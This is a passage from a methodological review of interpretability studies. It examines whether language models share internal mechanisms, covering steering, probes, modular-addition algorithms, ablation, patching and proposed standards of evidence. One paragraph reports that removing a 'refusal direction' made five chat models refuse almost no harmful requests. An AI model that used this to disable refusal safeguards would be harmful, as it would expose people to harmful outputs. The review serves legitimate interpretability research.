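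Each data point in this correlation is one dataset at one layer of one model, so the sample is not just six models. The correlations within single models are 0.77 and 0.81 for Qwen, 0.82 and 0.81 for Gemma, and 0.69 and 0.75 for Llama, an average of 0.78. The overall correlation is not clearly higher than these, as it would be if differences between models had produced it, so the relation plainly doesn't depend on those differences. The published figures don't show the exact share of variation between models, because they include no averages per model and no control for model.

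Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same relation separately in six models. This is more convincing than a single correlation across six models would be, because size, family and training data are fixed within each model. For the weakest of the six correlations, 0.69, they report a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.74, which is probably too narrow. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the number of datasets is a safer sample size. With 38 datasets, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.83, still well above zero.

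The main comparison has 48 correlations, because it reports both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients for four statistics in six models. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not change the result for the signal-to-noise ratio, but it might for the weakest statistic, where the paper counts a correlation of −0.08 as significant. Bhattarai and Alhanai also controlled for dataset and for layer, one at a time, and the Pearson correlation stayed at 0.74 both times. The Spearman correlation fell to 0.56 when they controlled for dataset, so part of the relation arises because some datasets are easier to steer at every layer.

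Part of the correlation may also be built into the measures. The researchers added each vector at its original length, so a longer vector pushes the model harder per unit, and length is also in the numerator of the ratio. In their breakdown of the 26 datasets on personality and opinions, squared length alone correlates with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the Llama models, where the full ratio still reaches 0.70 and 0.65. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a statistic that ignores it, the average alignment between the vector and the individual pairs of answers, correlates with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82 over all the datasets.

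The researchers propose that a high ratio means the vector has recovered the model's true direction for the trait. They tested this on 6,000 artificial data sets in which they had planted a direction, and the ratio correlated at 0.91 with the accuracy of the recovered direction. This shows that their explanation is coherent, but not that it is true of language models, because moving the two groups further apart in artificial data will almost inevitably raise both the ratio and the accuracy.

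Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their analyses as correlative, not causal, and note that a third factor could drive both separation and steerability. Each steerability score comes from an intervention, so only the link between the scores and the ratio is correlational. The study gives good evidence for a practical way to predict steering success in six models, but no evidence that the models implement any of the traits by the same steps.

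### Three empathy probes and twelve texts

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied whether three models represent empathy, defined as willingness to put a task aside to help someone. The models were Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama without safety training. Other language models wrote 50 pairs of texts about five scenarios, using a prompt that asked for empathy for one text in each pair and a prompt that asked for efficiency for the other. The empathy probe was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text in 35 of the pairs.

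On the other 15 pairs, the best layer of each model reached an AUROC of 0.996 or 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen empathetic text scores higher than a randomly chosen efficient one, so guessing would give 0.5. Cadile tried five layers per model and picked the best after seeing the test scores, but this makes little difference, since 14 of the 15 layers tested scored at least 0.96.

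What the probes detect is less certain. As a control, Cadile tried 100 random directions in Phi-3. Their average AUROC was 0.50, as expected, but the standard deviation was 0.24, compared with the roughly 0.11 expected for 30 texts if the two kinds of text didn't differ systematically. Many random directions therefore separate the two kinds fairly well, which suggests that the texts differ in many ways and are easy to tell apart.

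Removing 41 words such as "compassion" was a sensible check, and it didn't lower Phi-3's score. But the list covered words related to empathy, so the efficient texts may have kept their words about objectives and optimization, which a probe could use just as well.

Cadile compared the models on 12 new texts that Phi-3 wrote and humans scored for empathy. Phi-3's own probe correlated with the human scores at 0.71. The cross-model correlations were −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's, though the paper doesn't make clear whether these are correlations with the human scores or with the scores from Phi-3's probe. Cadile concludes that the models share the concept but implement it differently.

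Twelve texts are too few to rule out moderate agreement for Qwen or Dolphin, whose 95% intervals are −0.61 to 0.53 and −0.44 to 0.68. Phi-3's correlation of 0.71 also has a wide interval, from 0.23 to 0.91. That correlation was measured at layer 8, although Phi-3's detection was best at layer 12.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the test either. According to the paper, the probes disagree because each model stores empathy along a different direction, so one model's direction is meaningless in another. That would explain why Phi-3's direction fails inside Qwen, but in this test each model read the texts itself and scored them with its own probe. A probe gives one number per text, so if all three measured empathy, they would rank the texts similarly even if their directions differed. All three did separate the 30 test texts almost perfectly, so they must largely agree on those. More likely,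 at least some of the probes learned features of the original texts that don't carry over to new ones.

Cadile also added the empathy direction to each model's activations while the model wrote. This had the intended effect in 65% of cases for Qwen and 62% for Phi-3. In Dolphin, steering towards empathy worked 94% of the time, but steering away from it produced empty or repetitive output. Cadile reports no steering with random directions, so it is hard to judge how much of the success is specific to empathy. Cadile suggests that safety training makes models more robust to steering, but acknowledges that only one of the models lacked such training and that the idea needs testing on more.

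### The four studies side by side

The strongest results in these studies are about how similar two models' representations are, or about a relation that holds within each model separately, so they don't use models as data points. The two cross-model correlations, between emotion geometry and model size and between personality geometry and behaviour, are much weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Readers can discover this from the published values for individual models, and many papers would be easier to evaluate if they included a table of these values.

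| Study and claim | Models | One data point | Published result | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong: models arrange emotions alike | 5 instruct models, 4 families | A pair of emotions | 0.74 to 0.92 | Similar representations with one method; the role of shared text is untested |
| Jeong: emotion geometry changes with size | 12, in 6 pairs from 5 families | A model | −0.82 to −0.89 | A plausible trend of uncertain strength |
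| Hsu and colleagues: geometry goes with behaviour | 14, in 7 pairs from 2 families | A model | 0.68, or 0.69 with size controlled | An association in two families that size and instruct training may explain |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai: separation predicts steerability | 6, from 3 families | A dataset at one layer of one model | 0.76 overall, 0.69 to 0.82 within models | A relation that repeats in all six models |
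| Cadile: each model encodes empathy | 3, from 3 families | A text | AUROC of 0.996 to 1.00 | Each model distinguishes the two kinds of text |
| Cadile: the models encode it differently | 3, from 3 families | A text (12 in all) | −0.06 and 0.18 | Very little, because the intervals include moderate agreement |

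## When does a similarity amount to a shared mechanism?

Even if the studies in the previous section had covered hundreds of independent models, with no confounds and correlations known to two decimal places, they wouldn't establish that the models work alike. Different internal steps can produce the same behaviour, and a model can hold information that it doesn't use for the behaviour in question.

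In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a string of zeros and ones had an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer in each network. A set qualified if copying its activity from a run on another string changed the output to match that string more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found similar variation in five language models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in random seed. All five were at least 98.9% accurate on a name-completion task, but under a 95% threshold the smallest set had two attention heads in some models and three in others.

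These counts don't prove that the networks use different methods, because one network may use three units for the same step that another performs with two. Modular addition is a clearer case because researchers have written the competing algorithms as formulas.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. In the networks they studied most closely, training arranged the numbers around several circles. On each circle, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where the step *w* differs between circles. A network can use the positions of two numbers on a circle to compute their sum in at least two ways.

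The clock algorithm adds the angles. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so it has to multiply, using the identity cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer *c* a score, which is highest when *c* is the correct sum:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network works out which slice the midpoint is in. This takes absolute values, which are easier for a network's ordinary layers to compute than products. The resulting score has an extra factor:

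pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the two points, which lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. It doubles 15° to get 30°, again giving 1. But for 10 + 4, the two points are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and there is no direction to double. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

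The two formulas differ only in the factor that depends on *a* − *b*. Their scores correlate at about 0.90 over all inputs and candidate answers, so each explains about 81% of the variance in the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same 0.81 for artificial data, and warns that explained variance alone can't tell the algorithms apart. A better test is whether adding the pizza terms to the clock terms improves the fit. Adding them raised the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial pizza data, but by at most 0.0012 for the paper's trained networks.

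Zhong's group used two other tests, one for an effect of the extra factor and one for an effect of averaging. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low for a pizza network because the score depends on that difference. Gradient symmetry measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs. It is high when a network averages, because both inputs then affect the scores in the same way, and lower when a network multiplies, because the effect of changing one input then depends on the other.

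| Test | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza network's attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally, while the clock network learned its attention weights. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the design from the first to the second, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Every network in this comparison was perfectly accurate on the validation data, so accuracy would not have revealed the switch. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles.

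### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the fixed-attention and learned-attention ones. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and examined each group's activity as a whole, instead of studying single neurons.

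In both attention designs, the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention mostly formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers found the same disc in a downloaded copy of one of the original clock networks. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had already argued that both kinds of network approximate one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, despite low-level differences.

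The evidence for the shared disc is strong, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report differences between the designs in their appendix tables. They measured the distance between designs with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. For the inputs that activate neurons most strongly, the two attention designs were only 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from a design that keeps the two numbers separate. For gradient symmetry, though, the attention designs were 0.78 apart, and each was 1.24 to 1.35 from the separate-number design. A few neurons in the learned-attention networks also responded directly to the sum, as the clock algorithm requires.

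The disagreement is partly about the level of description. At a coarse level, both kinds of network run the same algorithm: they place the numbers on circles, combine them and read off the sum. They may differ in whether they average or multiply, and this difference can affect which inputs cause errors. A claim that two models share a mechanism therefore has to specify a level of detail. A workable criterion is that the models have matching internal quantities at that level, and that the same change to a matching quantity changes both models' behaviour in the same way.

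### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott modelled his five kinds of correspondence between circuits on neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by properties such as function, timing and connections. Applied to previous-token heads, his list gives these questions:

| Correspondence | Question | Result in the Pythia runs |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the heads do the same job? | Not tested |
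| Position | Are they in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth? | Limited agreement |
| Development | Do they appear at the same point in training? | Close agreement |
| Relations | Do they work with the same kinds of other components? | Not tested |
| Configuration | Do they occupy the same region of weight or activation space? | Not tested |

Trott argues that, of the five, probably only function is strictly necessary. A match in the others adds confidence, and a mismatch is informative too. For instance, if the same kind of head appears earlier in larger models, researchers can ask what about size causes this.

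In his Pythia experiment, strong attention to the previous token emerged in all four model sizes after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the random seed.

The training curves for attention to the previous token correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate highly, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The curves also began to rise at similar times, which is better evidence that the runs developed similarly.

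Trott measured only attention patterns, so these results don't show what the heads do. A head can attend to the previous token without any later component using the information it collects. Finding out whether the model relies on the head requires an intervention.

### Removing heads

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The researcher measures the model's accuracy before and after replacing the output of the chosen heads with something uninformative. A common replacement is each head's average output over many prompts, because setting the output to zero can give later layers values they don't normally receive. The essential control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, since damaging any part of a network may lower its accuracy.

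Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied this method to three models with about a billion active parameters each. One of the tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. In all three models, the right name scored higher than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu selected groups of heads by what they attend to, ablated each group, and recorded the change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction:

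| Heads removed, by what they attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Token after an earlier occurrence (induction) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| The repeated, wrong name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different kind of head. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, even though those heads look like the obvious source of the answer. Removing random heads from the same layers also raised accuracy, by 2.7 points on average, so the 7-point gain probably doesn't mean that the name-attending heads were harmful. A researcher who correlated attention to the correct name with accuracy across models would still count these heads as part of the explanation.

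Ablation can also miss components that matter. When Xu removed the correct-name and wrong-name heads from Pythia together, accuracy fell by 53 points, much more than the 26-point drop that their separate effects (+7 and −33) add up to. Apparently, one group can compensate for the loss of the other. A component may therefore contribute to the model's performance even if removing it alone has no effect.

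Xu repeated the exercise on three other tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main cause at a comparable strength. OLMoE relied most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks, but with differing strength. The study has only one training run per model, so the differences could come from the training data, the architecture or the random seed. It is still good evidence that three models can do a task about equally well while relying on different heads.

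### Swapping activations between prompts

Ablation shows whether a component matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching can show this by replacing a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Ann and Tom left, and Tom gave the keys to", and store every activation.
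2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information or calls for a different answer. Swapping the names would make the answer "Tom" instead of "Ann".
3. Run it on one of the prompts again, but replace the chosen component's activation with the stored one from the other run. Everything after that component proceeds as normal.

If the researcher puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and the model answers "Ann", the component is sufficient to restore the answer in that setting. If putting a corrupted activation into the clean run stops the model from answering "Ann", the component is necessary. The results can depend on the corrupted prompt, so researchers should try more than one kind. As controls, they can patch the same number of random components to measure how much any swap disturbs the model, and swap activations between prompts with the same answer, which should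 leave the answer unchanged.

Patching results also need the statistical care discussed earlier. Researchers often test many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and report any set that passes a threshold. When He and colleagues tested this practice on models whose true values they knew, it led to false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. In these cases, the best set's true value was half a percentage point below the threshold.

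Their alternative is to fix the candidate sets in advance and test them on new prompts until the evidence is strong enough. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about language models this way. In one family, three models recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models each needed exactly three. The number of heads needed can therefore also differ within a family, and it doesn't simply rise or fall with model size.

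### Carrying a direction from one model into another

Ablation and patching study one model at a time. A more direct test of sharing takes a direction that controls a behaviour in model A and checks whether it controls the same behaviour in model B. Since the two models' neurons don't correspond, the researcher translates the direction with a fitted map, a formula that predicts B's activations from A's:

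1. Find a direction in A and confirm that changing A's activity along it changes A's behaviour.
2. Run both models on the same prompts and fit the map, usually a linear one.
3. Pass A's direction through the map to get a direction in B.
4. Change B's activity along that direction on new prompts, and check whether its behaviour changes as A's did.

In the earlier example with four sentences about cats and dogs, the two animals are 6 units apart on neuron 1 in model A and 2 units apart in model B. The fitted map divides neuron 1's values by 3 and multiplies neuron 2's by 3. This turns A's step from cat to dog into exactly B's, although the models' CKA score was only 0.22. If B then continues "The cat" with "barks", the direction has the expected effect in both models.

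This test needs more controls than the others because the map can produce misleading results. Like plain CCA, a linear map can match unrelated models perfectly when the layer has more neurons than there are prompts. Testing the map on new prompts guards against this. The researcher should also pass random directions and directions for unrelated concepts through the same map, and repeat the test with a map fitted to mismatched prompts. None of these should change the behaviour in the expected way. A direction found in B itself shows how large an effect is possible. This kind of experiment could have tested Cadile's claim that models encode empathy differently.

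Even a successful transfer shows only that the same quantity matters in both models. Near their outputs, clock and pizza networks both represent the sum as a position on a circle. A fitted map could probably translate the "add one to the sum" direction between the two networks, even though they may have computed the sum differently.

A similar limit applies when researchers find a comparable direction separately in several models. In five chat models, He and colleagues found a direction that refusals depend on. The models originally refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but at most 1.4% with the direction removed. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. This is strong evidence that refusal can be controlled in the same way in all five models, but it doesn't show whether they use the same steps to recognize a harmful request.

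### Induction heads as a test case

Researchers have studied induction heads, which continue repeated text, using both correlations and interventions. Olsson and others argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to better predict later parts.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" found that, in models of many sizes, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning abruptly improved. In small models, interventions supported this correlation. Removing the heads reduced in-context learning, and changing the architecture so that the heads could form more easily also shifted when in-context learning improved. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

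Timing is weak evidence because many things change at once during early training. Trott cites several studies in which specialized circuits began to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. If several circuits appear together, each one's appearance will coincide with the improvement, whichever of them caused it. Training time is a confound here, much like model size.

Later interventions supported a narrower claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed different kinds of heads and found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on heads that carry a summary of the task, especially in larger models. Feucht and others (2025) found that models without their token-copying induction heads tended to paraphrase text instead of copying it word for word. In another example, from Xu's table, removing heads with the induction pattern lowered accuracy by only one to three points in all three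 models, although every prompt contained a repeated name.

There is therefore good evidence that many models contain induction heads and use them to copy text. The broader claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models relied more on correlation, and later intervention experiments have weakened it.

### Different circuits, one computation

The opposite mistake is to conclude that mechanisms differ because their circuits look different. Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with a copying task, in which the model should predict D after a prompt of the form "A B C D … A B C". They built prompts from rare tokens, common tokens, two groups of intermediate frequency, and a mixture that matched normal token frequencies. They ran a standard circuit-finding program three times under each of these five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in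 total.

The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't establish that models copy rare tokens by a special method. Connections found only with rare tokens also improved copying of common tokens, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections found under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between prompts with rare and common tokens also left the copying intact.

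A negative result like this needs evidence that the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these transformers, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

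The tests on Pythia had 80% power only for accuracy differences of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they could have missed smaller ones. They also couldn't detect specialization among the features inside a single component. Within those limits, the evidence for a single copying mechanism in each model is convincing.

How researchers test a circuit also matters. A strict test keeps only the connections that the program selected. A more common, lenient test keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. The lenient test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between good and bad circuits.

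These results also mean that the small overlap between Mahale's circuits doesn't prove that they describe different computations. Overlap between circuit diagrams is a poor measure of whether two circuits describe the same computation, whether they come from the same model or different ones. All the comparisons were within a single model, so a researcher could try the connections from one circuit under another condition. Connections in different models don't correspond exactly, so comparing models requires another method.

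### Comparing algorithms without identifying them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. Under their principle of interpretive equivalence, two descriptions of an algorithm are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such model, so they approximate the test with a score called congruity.

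To calculate the score, the researcher makes a variant of model A by altering components outside the circuit for the task, so the variant should still run A's algorithm. The researcher then checks whether the variant's representations are closer to A's or to B's, and does the same with a variant of B. If A and B share an algorithm, each variant should be closer to its own original in about half of the comparisons, which gives a score of 1. If the variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0.

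Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with varying architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity as well as a match.

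They then applied it to the name-completion task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies had reported one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This agrees with the earlier studies, but the two families also differ in training data and other respects that could affect their representations. High congruity within a family might reflect those other similarities rather than a shared algorithm. A stronger test would use two models from one family with different algorithms, or models from different families with the same algorithm. The method also requires a known circuit, because the researcher has to know which components can change safely. It measures similarity by how well a linear formula converts one model's representations into the other's. Because GPT-2 small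 has 768 values per layer and there were only 200 sentences, the result depends on how the researchers restricted the formula.

### One direction in fifteen languages

Interventions can also test whether languages share a mechanism. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) covers three grammatical constructions in fifteen languages and four models, though not every construction in every language. One is subject-verb agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".

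They searched for a single direction in the model's activations that controls the choice between "is" and "are". Suppose *b* is the activation for the sentence with "man", *s* is the activation at the same place for the sentence with "men", and *d* is a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces *b* with

*b* + (*s*·*d* − *b*·*d*)*d*

Here *s*·*d* and *b*·*d* measure how far each activation extends along *d*. The formula replaces *b*'s value along *d* with *s*'s and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged. If *d* encodes grammatical number, the model should now prefer "are" after "The man near the cabinet". Training adjusts *d* to make this change as reliable as possible.

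A direction found with English sentences often had the same effect when applied to sentences in other languages. For example, changing the English number direction could make the model switch between "è" and "sono" in Italian. Directions from the other languages and constructions behaved similarly.

Training selects the direction for its effect, so it might find one that can force almost any pair of words. To check for this, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on arbitrary word pairs, such as "dog" and "run", or tested existing directions on them. As a second control, they applied each direction to the other constructions, where it shouldn't work. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in either control, after correction for multiple comparisons.

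Transfer was also stronger between languages with more similar syntax, for all three constructions. This is harder to explain if the directions merely connect words with their translations, and the researchers found further evidence against that explanation when they tried other words. Model size had no significant overall effect, but with only four models, two of them from the Llama 3.2 family, the study had little chance of detecting one.

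Each of these transfers takes place within a single model. English and Italian sentences pass through the same layers, so the researchers could reuse a direction without fitting a map. The pattern appears in four models, which suggests that sharing grammar between languages is common, but mGPT and Llama could do it in different ways. To test whether they use the same mechanism, a researcher would have to transfer the agreement direction from one model to the other.

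## What should be required before a claim of shared mechanism is accepted?

Even if a researcher carried the agreement direction from mGPT into Llama, readers would still have to decide how well it must work, and in how many models, to justify the term "shared mechanism". The field has no agreed answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way of checking its experiments. As an example, they cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

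### Standards that researchers have proposed

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, has the most detailed proposal for comparisons between models. Under its *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization*, a mechanism generalises only if it appears in at least one other model family, not just in other sizes of the same model. The researcher also has to state the rule for deciding that components match and the score that unrelated components would get. The framework's *External Validity* adds that the researcher should fix the rule before looking for a match and report a score instead of a yes or no.

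These are good requirements, but some of the suggested matching rules don't work until the researcher has fitted a map between the models or paired their components some other way. This applies to the cosine similarity between directions in the two models, which has a threshold of 0.7 on one page and 0.6 on the other, and to the required overlap of at least 0.4 between the two sets of components. A rule based on what a head does avoids this problem. For induction heads, the framework's best-supported example, the rule uses how strongly a head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. According to the same page, there is no agreed criterion for matching circuits across architectures.

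A match in a second family is also weak evidence if the evidence in the first model is weak. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives the example of a score of 0.48 on a causal test where random vectors score 0.44. The framework's own project hasn't yet satisfied Criterion E6. It has made initial structural checks in Gemma-2B and Qwen-0.5B but has not completed a causal test in either. There is little public sign that other groups use the framework.

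Lin advises psychologists who study language models to treat results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive. He bases this on an analogy with studies of human participants, in which methods for clustered data become unreliable when there are very few clusters. Five is therefore a minimum, and reaching it does not guarantee reliable inference. Lin suggests using 20 or more language models when fitting multilevel models, which estimate how much the language models vary. He also writes that no single cut-off separates safe from unsafe inference in every design.

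Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes three tests in sequence: predict the behaviour of unseen models, intervene on the proposed mechanism, then check that the claim holds under new conditions without changing any settings. The paper demonstrates this on small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Among 300 new networks, the preregistered prediction was right for 97.8% of those it flagged. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, so the tests can reject ideas. But few researchers could repeat this with large language models, because it requires training hundreds of new networks.

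Lin and Liu (*Position*, 2026; a different Lin) want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions under which the evidence would support it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. They checked ten interpretability papers, and two people then coded a set of 30. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions. This finding did not depend on the coding rules, though the exact counts for some other problems did.

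Some studies already follow stricter practices. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which examines the non-transformer language model Mamba-2, preregistered its grid of interventions, added a comparison with Pythia as a dated amendment before running it, and labelled later controls as post hoc. It also repeated part of the work on a second collection of text, and one finding turned out to be specific to the first. Without the repeat, the paper would probably have reported that finding as a general property of the model.

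Readers can check how small a paper's significant p-values are. In a study with 80% power, about three-quarters of significant results have a p-value below 0.01. A paper whose results mostly fall between 0.01 and 0.05 was probably underpowered or selective. Researchers can easily collect more data points if these are prompts, but this is much harder if they are models. With 12 models, a p-value below 0.001 requires a correlation of at least 0.82.

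### Wording that fits the evidence

A weak study does little harm if its authors describe it accurately. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need, using refusal as the example. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the intervention works under the tested conditions. This result doesn't show that the activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new kinds of prompts.

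Mechanistic Validity has a similar example from the name-completion task. If removing an attention head harms performance, the head is causally necessary for the task. To claim that the head "implements the name-moving algorithm", a researcher also needs to show that swapping its activity between prompts has the same effect as swapping the corresponding quantity in the algorithm.

Neither scheme covers every step from a cross-model correlation to a shared mechanism, so the table below combines the proposals above with the calculations in earlier sections to cover them all. The combination is this report's own, not a published standard.

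| What a paper may say | Minimum design | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "These two models have similar representations" | A named measure, settings and inputs; scores for shuffled inputs and untrained networks, after the same search over layers | Whether either model uses what they have in common |
| "These properties vary together in these models" | One data point per model, with every value published; no p-value for fewer than five independent models | Everything about other models |
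| "These properties vary together across model families" | Enough independent families for about 80% power; results with and without size held fixed; correction for all tests run | The cause |
| "One property predicts the other in new families" | An analysis fixed in advance and run on unused families, which predicts better than size does | The cause |
| "These components contribute to the behaviour in each model tested" | An intervention in every model, with random components as a control | Whether the components do the same job |
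| "These models share a mechanism" | A stated level of detail; a matching rule fixed in advance; the same change to matching quantities has the same predicted effect in every model; a test that a rival algorithm would fail | Finer differences, and other models |
| "Models of this kind share a mechanism" | The same tests in a representative sample of independent families, with a lower bound on the share that pass | Exceptions |

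A study doesn't have to work through the rows in order. For example, interventions in three models can show that certain components matter in each, without any cross-model correlation. Even successful prediction in new families can result from a confound they share with the old ones. Under these rules, the size trend in Jeong's emotion study and the link between geometry and behaviour found by Hsu and colleagues would belong in the second row.

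The sixth row is the hardest to satisfy because it requires a way to tell algorithms apart. Sun and Toneva's congruity score is one candidate, since they calibrated it on networks with known algorithms. Another is a prediction about unusual errors, such as those the pizza algorithm makes on nearly opposite numbers.

A stricter standard is the highest grade in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, which requires researchers to know the function of every component, confirm a new quantitative prediction, and find the boundary beyond which the mechanism fails. One of its two examples is a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. The full standard is too much to ask of every claim about large models, but a prediction and a boundary are feasible in most studies.

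### A study from start to finish

The invented data on head counts and copying accuracy concerned the claim that language models use previous-token heads to copy repeated text. A researcher could test this claim properly as follows.

The researcher first writes down which models the claim covers, for example openly released transformers with one to eight billion parameters. They list every family that qualifies and take one model from each, as close as possible to three billion parameters so that size varies little. They leave out any model whose developers started from another family's weights. If 15 families remain, the researcher randomly assigns three to development and holds out the other 12 for the test.

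The researcher uses the three development families to settle the method, including the rule for finding the heads. The heads' location varied between Trott's Pythia runs, so a rule such as "use layer 4" would miss them in some models. A better rule is to take every head, in any layer, that gives at least half its attention to the previous token on a separate set of texts. The researcher can adjust this threshold while working on the development families, but not afterwards.

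The next step is to measure how much results vary by chance. Barez and colleagues list agreement between random seeds as one measure of whether a finding is stable, and the nine Pythia runs of each size make this easy to check. Suppose the researcher removes the heads from all nine runs of one size, and the loss of copying accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 11 points about 5% of the time, so an 8-point difference between two families in the main study could easily be due to the random seed. The estimate is rough, because with nine runs the true standard deviation could be nearly twice as large, and the biggest model in Trott's set has only 410 million parameters. The nine runs still count as one family.

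The researcher then calculates power. If head count and copying accuracy truly correlate at 0.7, and each measurement has a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation is 0.63. With twelve families, a test would detect it only about 60% of the time, so a non-significant result would mean little. *Before the Choice* (2026) estimated even lower power, about 35%, for one planned test and dropped the test because readers might have taken a failure as a general refutation.

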